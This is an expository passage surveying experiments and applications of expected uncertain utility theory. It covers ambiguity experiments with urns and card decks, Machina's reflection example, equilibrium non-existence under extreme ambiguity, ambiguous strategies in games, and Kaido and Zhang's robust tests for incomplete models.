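For two fixed prizes, a person who follows expected uncertain utility has the same t whatever the odds. In *The uncertainty triangle*, Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2020) tested a formula identical to the theory's rule for such bets. Their 203 subjects could win 60 or 20 Swiss francs. Each option stated a minimum probability for each prize and left the remaining probability unassigned. For example, an option might guarantee at least a 40 percent chance of each prize and leave the other 20 percent open.

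The bets paid according to the number on a ball drawn from an urn of 100. In this example, balls numbered 1 to 40 paid 20 francs and balls numbered 61 to 100 paid 60. The 20 balls with numbers in between paid 60 francs if even and 20 if odd, and the experimenters did not know how many were even. Students and staff had written the numbers on balls in sealed envelopes, following instructions that the experimenters did not see, and the subjects knew this.

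Subjects faced 25 menus of six options. Within each menu they could trade unassigned probability for guaranteed probability at a fixed rate, and the rate varied across menus. If a person's t is constant, her choice at one rate restricts her choices at others. For example, someone who prefers a known fifty-fifty chance to a completely unassigned one must also choose the known lottery whenever the rate is more favourable to it.

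By the main criterion, 120 subjects (59 percent) behaved as if their attitude was constant. They fell into three groups:

| Share of the 120 | Estimated t | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.417 | averse |
| 30% | 0.483 | nearly neutral |
| 22% | 0.605 | seeking |

Subjects met the criterion if at least 20 of their 25 choices fit. With a cut-off of 21, the number who meet it drops to 103. The other 83 subjects mostly became more averse to unassigned probability as their guaranteed chance of the better prize rose. Expected uncertain utility allows t to vary with the prizes, but the prizes never changed here, so these subjects' choices contradict the theory, but not the idea of setting known probabilities apart. Theories that let aversion depend on how good an act is, such as one version of expected balanced uncertain utility, might describe these choices.

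Burghart and colleagues told their subjects which probabilities were unassigned, so the results concern attitudes to ambiguity and not how people themselves divide events into those with known and unknown probabilities. All three estimates of t are also fairly close to one half. A subject who assumed that about half the middle balls were even would behave as though t were one half without finding the draw ambiguous.

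### Are diffuse events interchangeable?

Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017), in *Partial Ambiguity*, varied what subjects knew about decks of 100 red and black cards. In their main experiment, 188 subjects chose between bets on each deck and a series of rising sure payments. The scores below reflect how many sure payments a subject turned down before switching, so a higher score means she valued the bet more.

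| Possible number of red cards | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.89 |
| 25 to 75 | 6.35 |
| 25 or 75 | 6.11 |
| 0 to 25, or 75 to 100 | 5.84 |
| 0 to 100 | 5.69 |
| 0 or 100 | 7.12 |

In each of the last three decks, the probability of red could be as low as 0 or as high as 1. If subjects know nothing beyond these descriptions, drawing a red card is a diffuse event in all three decks, and the theory requires it to have the same score in each. Yet subjects valued the deck that was all one colour far more than the completely unknown deck.

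A defender can say that subjects thought "all red" and "all black" equally likely, which would make the last deck as good as a fair coin. This fits the 80 subjects who valued it the same as the deck with 50 red cards, though 74 valued it less and 34 valued it more. But the completely unknown deck doesn't favour either colour, so anyone who relies on symmetry for one deck has the same reason to rely on it for the other. A more natural explanation is that the number of possible compositions matters to people, as well as the lowest and highest probabilities.

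A second experiment, with 106 students in Singapore and a prize of 40 Singapore dollars, poses a greater problem for the theory. Chew and colleagues included a deck with either 10 or 90 red cards. Under the theory, a bet on this deck should be worth 0.1 + 0.8t, and a bet on the all-one-colour deck should be worth t. Anyone averse to ambiguity, with t below one half, should therefore prefer the 10-or-90 deck. On average, the students valued the bet on the all-one-colour deck significantly more.

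The same experiment allows a test that does not depend on which events are diffuse. With fixed prizes, the earlier formula implies that the total value of a bet on an event and a bet on its complement cannot be below 1 for one event and above 1 for another. So a person who values red and black equally must find every ambiguous deck at least as good as the known one, or every ambiguous deck no better than it. Of the 106 students, 77 did one or the other, including 16 who valued all the decks the same. Some of the other 29 may have made mistakes, since small errors across 15 decks can easily produce a mixed pattern.

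### Do only the best and worst outcomes matter?

Machina's urn separates expected uncertain utility from the Choquet model. L'Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, tested it with real subjects. *From Ambiguity Aversion to a Generalized Expected Utility* (2015) describes one version, in which ten balls are red or yellow and ten are black or green:

| Act | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
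|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $50 | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| f₂ | $50 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| f₃ | $75 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| f₄ | $75 | $25 | $50 | $50 |

Subjects choose between f₁ and f₂, and between f₃ and f₄. Under the Choquet model, someone who prefers f₁ to f₂ must also prefer f₃ to f₄. Under expected uncertain utility, the same person must prefer f₄ to f₃, because f₁ and f₄ both have utility ½v(50) + ½u(25, 75), while f₂ and f₃ both have utility ½u(25, 50) + ½u(50, 75).

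Over 70 percent of L'Haridon and Placido's subjects violated the Choquet requirement. In a companion version that changes the lowest prize instead of the highest, 68 of 94 students violated it, according to *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (2016). Indifferent subjects choosing at random would do so only about half the time. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011) argue in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* that Machina's examples also contradict maxmin, alpha-maxmin, variational preferences and the smooth model.

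*Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making* (2017) reports a later repeat with 200 participants, which gave weaker results for the companion version. In that version, 64 participants chose f₁ and f₄, and 59 chose f₂ and f₃. The paper treats this as a disagreement with L'Haridon and Placido, whose subjects tended to choose f₁ and f₄. But expected uncertain utility allows either pair, depending on the interval utility, so it fits the choices of 123 of the 200. The choices of the other 77 fit the Choquet requirement.

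These experiments support an interval utility whose two ends interact. They do not test whether middle prizes matter, because each half of the urn has only two colours. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes: Comment* reports an experiment based on a later thought experiment by Machina. Subjects were not indifferent between the two acts, but the paper is about whether people would rather face uncertainty about higher prizes or lower ones.

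Burghart and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they left for future research. The experimenter would tell a subject only that she will get one of three prizes. If she is neutral between known and unassigned probabilities when there are two prizes, the test would show whether she values this like an equal chance of all three or like an even chance of the best and the worst. For prizes of $0, $80 and $90, a risk-neutral subject would name a value of about $57 in the first case and $45 in the second. An even simpler test would be to raise the middle prize and see whether the subject's valuation changes.

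### Does the line between known and unknown stay in place?

If insensitivity reflects probability that a person cannot assign, it should increase when an event is made harder to judge. Henkel (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, measured perceived ambiguity and insensitivity, and varied how much ambiguity subjects perceived. The two measures were highly correlated across individuals, and raising perceived ambiguity raised insensitivity. Perceived ambiguity was unrelated to ambiguity aversion. Similarly, Baillon, Huang and colleagues found that time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion.

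Both results support treating perception and attitude as separate, as expected uncertain utility does. Neither shows that people's perceptions take the form of a prior on a sigma-algebra, since models with sets of probabilities make the same separation. The time-pressure result also suggests that the division between events with known and unknown probabilities can change while the facts stay the same. A subject in a hurry may leave more probability unassigned than she would with more time, so a prior measured in one setting may not predict her choices in another.

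*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) goes further by modeling perception as something a person chooses, subject to a penalty. She can perceive more ambiguity when evaluating one act than another, which can produce the choices Machina expected in another of his examples. The model is theoretical, but if it is right, there may be no fixed collection of ideal events.

Chew and colleagues' experiments with compound lotteries raise doubts about which events people treat as having known probabilities, even when they have all the relevant numbers. A random draw first decided how many of the 100 cards were red, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, so the probability of drawing red was one half. Subjects gave this bet a mean score of 5.83, close to the 5.69 for the completely unknown deck and far below the 7.89 for the deck with 50 red cards.

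Attitudes towards ambiguity and towards compound lotteries also went together in individuals. Thirty-one subjects valued every compound lottery the same as the simple one, and 30 of them were neutral towards ambiguity. Of the other 157, 147 were not neutral. Perhaps these subjects didn't combine the two stages into a single probability, in which case the experimenter's announcement didn't make the probability known to them. Or perhaps they did combine the stages but disliked the extra one, in which case they knew the probability but didn't treat it the way the theory requires.

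### Can an urn produce a diffuse event?

Few subjects know so little about an urn that its events are diffuse for them. Someone told only that an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, may still think a mixture more likely than 100 balls of one colour, and may have ideas about how experimenters fill urns. The theory requires an insensitivity index of 1 for a set of diffuse events, but Baillon and colleagues cite a study by Kilka and Weber whose results imply values between 0.41 and 0.61. Although that study used natural sources of uncertainty and subjects' own judgements of likelihood, it suggests that people can usually tell likely events from unlikely ones even when they cannot give exact probabilities.

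Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that in typical Ellsberg experiments someone else knows the "unknown" probabilities. Subjects may also avoid the bet because they fear being at a disadvantage, just as they would avoid betting against someone who has seen the cards. Burghart and colleagues' sealed envelopes address this problem, but using them means telling subjects more about how the urn was filled.

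Payment methods can also hide ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random, so that subjects take every question seriously. A subject who bets on red in one question and black in another can treat the random selection as a coin toss between the two bets, which gives her an even chance of winning no matter what the urn contains. In Baillon, Halevy and Li's *Randomize at your own Risk* (2021), about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects appeared to treat their choices as one combined problem. If the random selection removes the ambiguity for them, that is evidence against expected uncertain utility, because under the theory an ideal coin toss between two such bets does not benefit them.

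Subjects may doubt the announced probabilities as well. Experimenters find a matching probability by having a subject compare an ambiguous bet with a lottery whose odds are supposed to be known. Suppose she suspects that the lottery is rigged and treats a stated 50 percent chance as a 40 percent chance. A bet that she also values as a 40 percent chance then gets a matching probability of 50 percent, and she looks neutral to ambiguity when she is averse to it in both the bet and the lottery. Letting subjects inspect the device and choose the winning colour can reduce such suspicion, but it does not guarantee that the lottery is ideal in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense.

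No finite experiment can directly establish that an event is ideal. One clear reversal can show that it is not, but any number of trials without a reversal leaves other acts untested. Showing that an event is diffuse is even harder, because the experimenter would have to rule out every piece of partial knowledge the subject might have. More promising tests compare several choices by the same person and do not require proof that any particular event is ideal or diffuse. For example, an experiment could test the requirement that, with fixed prizes, a person cannot be averse to ambiguity about one event and drawn to it about another.

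## What does the theory imply for markets and statistical tests?

Economists often use a theory of choice as part of a larger model. In *general equilibrium* theory, for example, each person starts with an endowment of goods, takes prices as given and buys the bundle she likes best. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which total demand equals total supply for every good. To allow for uncertainty, economists treat grain delivered only after a drought and grain delivered only after a good year as two goods with separate prices.

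Correia-da-Silva (2015), in *Generic non-existence of general equilibrium with EUU preferences under extreme ambiguity*, found that equilibrium prices usually do not exist when people follow expected uncertain utility theory. The result applies to economies with finitely many people and a total endowment with at least three possible values that are extremely ambiguous, meaning that any relative probabilities are admissible.

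### Why the market fails to clear

Suppose two farmers will together harvest 20 tonnes of grain in a drought, 30 in a normal year and 60 in a good year. Each owns half of every harvest. The three kinds of year are diffuse events for both farmers, and both have the interval utility u(x, y) = ½ log x + ½ log y.

The farmers care only about the lowest and highest amounts of grain, so paying for a middle amount wastes money. A farmer gets the interval [x, y] most cheaply by buying x tonnes for every kind of year and the extra y − x tonnes for only the cheapest kind. Neither farmer's extra can be for drought years, because some other kind of year would then have less grain than a drought year. The market therefore clears only if one farmer buys 10 extra tonnes for normal years and the other buys 40 for good years. But two identical farmers facing the same prices buy the same amount of extra grain,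 so no prices clear the market.

The market would clear if one farmer owned exactly a fifth of every harvest, since she could buy the 10 tonnes and the other farmer the 40. It would not clear if ownership changed slightly. In a very large population, a group owning a fifth of the grain could always buy the extra for normal years. Correia-da-Silva finds that an equilibrium always exists when there is a continuum of people, each too small to affect the total.

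The usual existence proof assumes that preferences are *convex*, meaning that an average of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. The farmers' preferences are not convex. For example, a farmer may be indifferent between 35 tonnes in normal years and 10 otherwise, and 35 tonnes in good years and 10 otherwise. Averaging the two bundles gives her 22.5 tonnes in both normal and good years, which lowers the top of her interval from 35 to 22.5.

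The inner measure alone does not cause this failure. If the farmers cared only about the lowest amount, their preferences would be convex and the market would clear. Drought grain would have a positive price, and the surplus in other years would be free. Alpha-maxmin with the widest set of measures and α = ½ gives the farmers in the example their original preferences, so the market still fails to clear. *Knight–Walras Equilibria* (2016) proves that an equilibrium exists for a class of preferences that includes the smooth model, but it uses a different pricing rule, under which a plan costs its highest expected value over a set of probability distributions.

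An earlier working paper, *Non-existence of general equilibrium with EUU preferences* (Correia-da-Silva, 2014), made the broader claim that equilibrium typically fails to exist whenever everyone sees some events as ambiguous. The farmers' example shows why extreme ambiguity matters. Suppose the farmers give the three kinds of year equal probabilities but leave some probability unassigned. If at most 40 percent is unassigned, there is an equilibrium in which each farmer keeps her own grain, because grain in a normal year now has some value to her. Above 40 percent, no prices clear the market. An equilibrium also exists if the harvest can only be 20 or 60 tonnes, since both farmers then buy their extra grain for the good year.

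### Trading when some contingencies are unforeseen

People may also fail to distinguish events because they have not thought of them. Auster, Kettering and Kochov (2024, *Sequential trading with coarse contingencies*) study traders who maximise expected utility but group some contingencies together. For example, a trader who is equally likely to have 10 or 12 units of income might plan as though she will have 11. She later learns that both amounts are possible, but before she finds out which she will have, so she can still buy insurance.

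If the unforeseen shocks change how income is divided but not the total, this ignorance need not affect anyone's consumption. In complete markets, people insure fully against such shocks at fair prices. A shock that averages zero therefore leaves a trader's wealth unchanged, so overlooking it does not lead her to save too little.

Shocks to the total are different. In an example from the 2022 working version, two people with logarithmic utility each expect 10 units in each of three periods. In one of two equally likely middle-period states, they discover that the first person will have either 20 units or nothing in the last period. If they had known from the start that this could happen, the first person would have consumed 17/36 of the total in every period and state. Instead, she consumes half until the discovery and 15/36 afterwards, because she pays for all the insurance after the discovery.

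She may even be unable to pay her debts. In another example, a borrower has 1 unit in each of the first two periods and expects 10 in the third. She borrows enough to owe 16.5 in the second period, planning to repay by borrowing again. She then learns that her third-period income will be 100 with probability 1/10 and zero otherwise. To repay, she would have to sell claims on that income for at least 0.155 per unit. At that price or higher, the lender would buy too few for her to repay, so no price clears the market.

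These results do not require expected uncertain utility, but the irrelevance result does require traders to plan for their average income within a coarse event. Auster and colleagues note that writers on ambiguity, including Gul and Pesendorfer, have considered people who plan for the worst income instead. If everyone did so, the incomes they planned for would add up to less than the true total, and they would have to revise their plans even when the total held no surprises.

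### Games with unknown opponents

A player in a game usually needs a belief about what the others know, because the others' actions depend on it. Beißner and Khan (2019), in *On Hurwicz–Nash equilibria of non-Bayesian games under incomplete information*, drop this requirement. Their players move simultaneously, and none has a prior over the information the others use. The players' preferences come from Gul and Pesendorfer's 2015 theory, which weighs the worst and best expected values.

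For example, suppose two firms each know their own cost and decide whether to enter a market. Neither can say how likely the other is to have a low cost. Staying out pays zero, and entry pays:

| | Rival stays out | Rival enters | Value with α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 6 | −2 | 0.4 |
| High cost | 4 | −4 | −1.6 |

If a firm's rival enters only when the rival's cost is low, the rival's entry is a diffuse event for the firm. A firm that puts a weight of α = 0.7 on the worst case should then enter when its own cost is low and stay out when it is high. This is an equilibrium if both firms have the same α. At α = 0.8 it is no longer an equilibrium, because entering with a low cost is worth −0.4.

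Beißner and Khan prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists when players have finitely many actions and their private information is "diffused" and "dispersed". Their proof uses every admissible extension of each player's prior to the other players' information. Alpha-maxmin with the same set of extensions would give the same payoffs, but an inner measure alone would not, because the firms' choices depend on α.

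### Making a strategy ambiguous

A player can also try to create ambiguity. In a game by Joseph Greenberg, players A and B each choose peace or war. If both choose peace, they and player C each get 4. If war breaks out, C can punish only one of A and B and does not know who started it. In the only Nash equilibrium, war is certain and C punishes each with probability one half. A then expects 4.5 from starting a war, compared with 4 from peace.

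*How to make ambiguous strategies* (Pintér, 2022) shows how C could commit to punishing A or B with a probability that nobody can calculate. A maxmin player then expects nothing from starting a war, so A and B both choose peace and C gets 4 instead of 0.5.

The procedure starts with a probability defined on only some events and extends it to one more event at a time. Each new probability must lie between the event's inner and outer measures. In Ellsberg's urn, "red or black" could have any probability from 1/3 to 1. Choosing 1/2 would fix black at 1/6 and yellow at 1/2. Pintér chooses the number with a method that Jack Stecher, Timothy Shields and John Dickhaut developed for experiments. It draws each number from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The distribution is centred on the previous number, and its spread depends on the number before that. The sample quantiles never converge,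 so an observer cannot learn the odds from the draws.

Pintér also proves that every belief function on a finite space comes from an inner measure on a larger one, so any strategy described by a belief function can be carried out this way. Such a strategy may not deter A. In expected uncertain utility, a risk-neutral A values starting a war at 9t, because the payoff is either 0 or 9, and chooses peace only if t is below 4/9. A player who considers the two punishments equally likely because nothing favours either would start the war.

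*The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (2024) considers a leader who commits to a set of mixed strategies against maxmin followers. Against a single follower, ambiguity can help the leader if the follower must play a pure strategy, but not if the follower may randomise. With several followers, it can help even when the leader must make the same commitment to all of them. The single-follower result would change under expected uncertain utility, because an ideal coin toss between two actions does not hedge against ambiguity in that theory. A follower with t = 0 would therefore gain nothing by randomising and would be as vulnerable as one who must play a pure strategy.

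### Testing a model that predicts a set of outcomes

Some economic models only partly determine the outcome. Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, use the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm's profit as the only entrant is a random amount that the researcher cannot observe. If both enter, competition changes each firm's profit by θ, which is zero or negative. When each firm would make money alone but lose money if both entered, either could be the sole entrant, and the model does not determine which.

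Suppose the profits are independent standard normal variables and θ is about −0.67 for both firms. The model then predicts:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 4/16 |
| Both enter | 1/16 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 5/16 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 5/16 |
| Exactly one enters, but it could be either | 1/16 |

The last row resembles a row of an ideal split. The unobserved profits have known probabilities, but the rule that selects the entrant does not. The lowest probability of an event is therefore the total probability of the predictions contained in that event, so the lowest probabilities form a belief function. The probability that only firm 1 enters is between 5/16 and 6/16.

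A researcher might test whether competition matters. Under the null hypothesis, θ = 0 and each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the observed outcome under the alternative by its probability under the null, and rejects the null when the ratio is large. Here the alternative allows many distributions, so there is no single ratio.

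A 1973 theorem by Peter Huber and Volker Strassen solves this problem with a *least favourable pair* of distributions, one from each hypothesis. The distribution from the null hypothesis makes false rejections most likely, and the one from the alternative makes correct rejections least likely. Among tests that keep the false rejection rate within its limit, a test based on the ratio of these distributions has the highest guaranteed *power*, which is the chance of detecting the alternative under the worst selection rule. Kaido and Zhang find the pair by minimising a convex measure of the difference between the two distributions, while requiring each to give every event at least the lower probability that its hypothesis implies.

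In the entry example, the least favourable alternative splits the last row evenly between the firms:

| Outcome | Null | Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Both enter | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.25 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 1/4 | 5.5/16 | 1.375 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 1/4 | 5.5/16 | 1.375 |

With data from many markets, selection could follow a hidden pattern; for instance, firm 1 might always win in some regions. Kaido and Zhang prove that if the unobserved profits are independent across markets, the least favourable pair for the whole sample is the product of the pairs for the separate markets. The researcher can therefore multiply the ratios even if the observed outcomes depend on one another in unknown ways.

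When the competition effect is the same for both firms, the best test counts how many of the markets with at least one entrant have two, regardless of which firm enters alone in the others. Without competition effects, a third of the markets with an entrant should have two, compared with a twelfth under the alternative above. With 20 such markets, a 5 percent test rejects the hypothesis of no competition effects if at most two have both firms, and with a probability of about three-quarters if exactly three do. It detects the alternative with a probability of about 88 percent, whatever the selection rule.

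Kaido and Zhang also simulated a test of one pair of unequal competition effects against another, and compared the robust test with one that assumes independent selection in each market. The table gives the false rejection rates for 1,000 markets and a 5 percent limit:

| Selection rule | Robust test | Test assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Independent across markets | 0.2% | 4.7% |
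| Shared within clusters of 100 markets | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| The same for all markets | 2.8% | 16.6% |

The robust test is very cautious when selection happens to be independent, which is the price of protection against the other cases.

Some hypotheses are too close together for any test to guarantee more power than its false rejection rate. In another of Kaido and Zhang's examples, half of all people have good prospects only in sector 1, a sixth only in sector 0, a sixth in both and a sixth in neither. Those with good prospects in both may choose either sector. If up to a sixth of the population moved from having good prospects only in sector 1 to having them only in sector 0, the choices of those with good prospects in both could hide the change completely.

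The tests do not require expected uncertain utility. Kaido and Zhang cite Gul and Pesendorfer for an axiomatic foundation for belief functions, but the tests use only the lower probabilities, so any model with the same lower probabilities gives the same tests. Ranking tests by guaranteed power corresponds to t = 0. A researcher with a positive t would also give weight to a test's power under the most helpful selection rule, and might prefer a different test.
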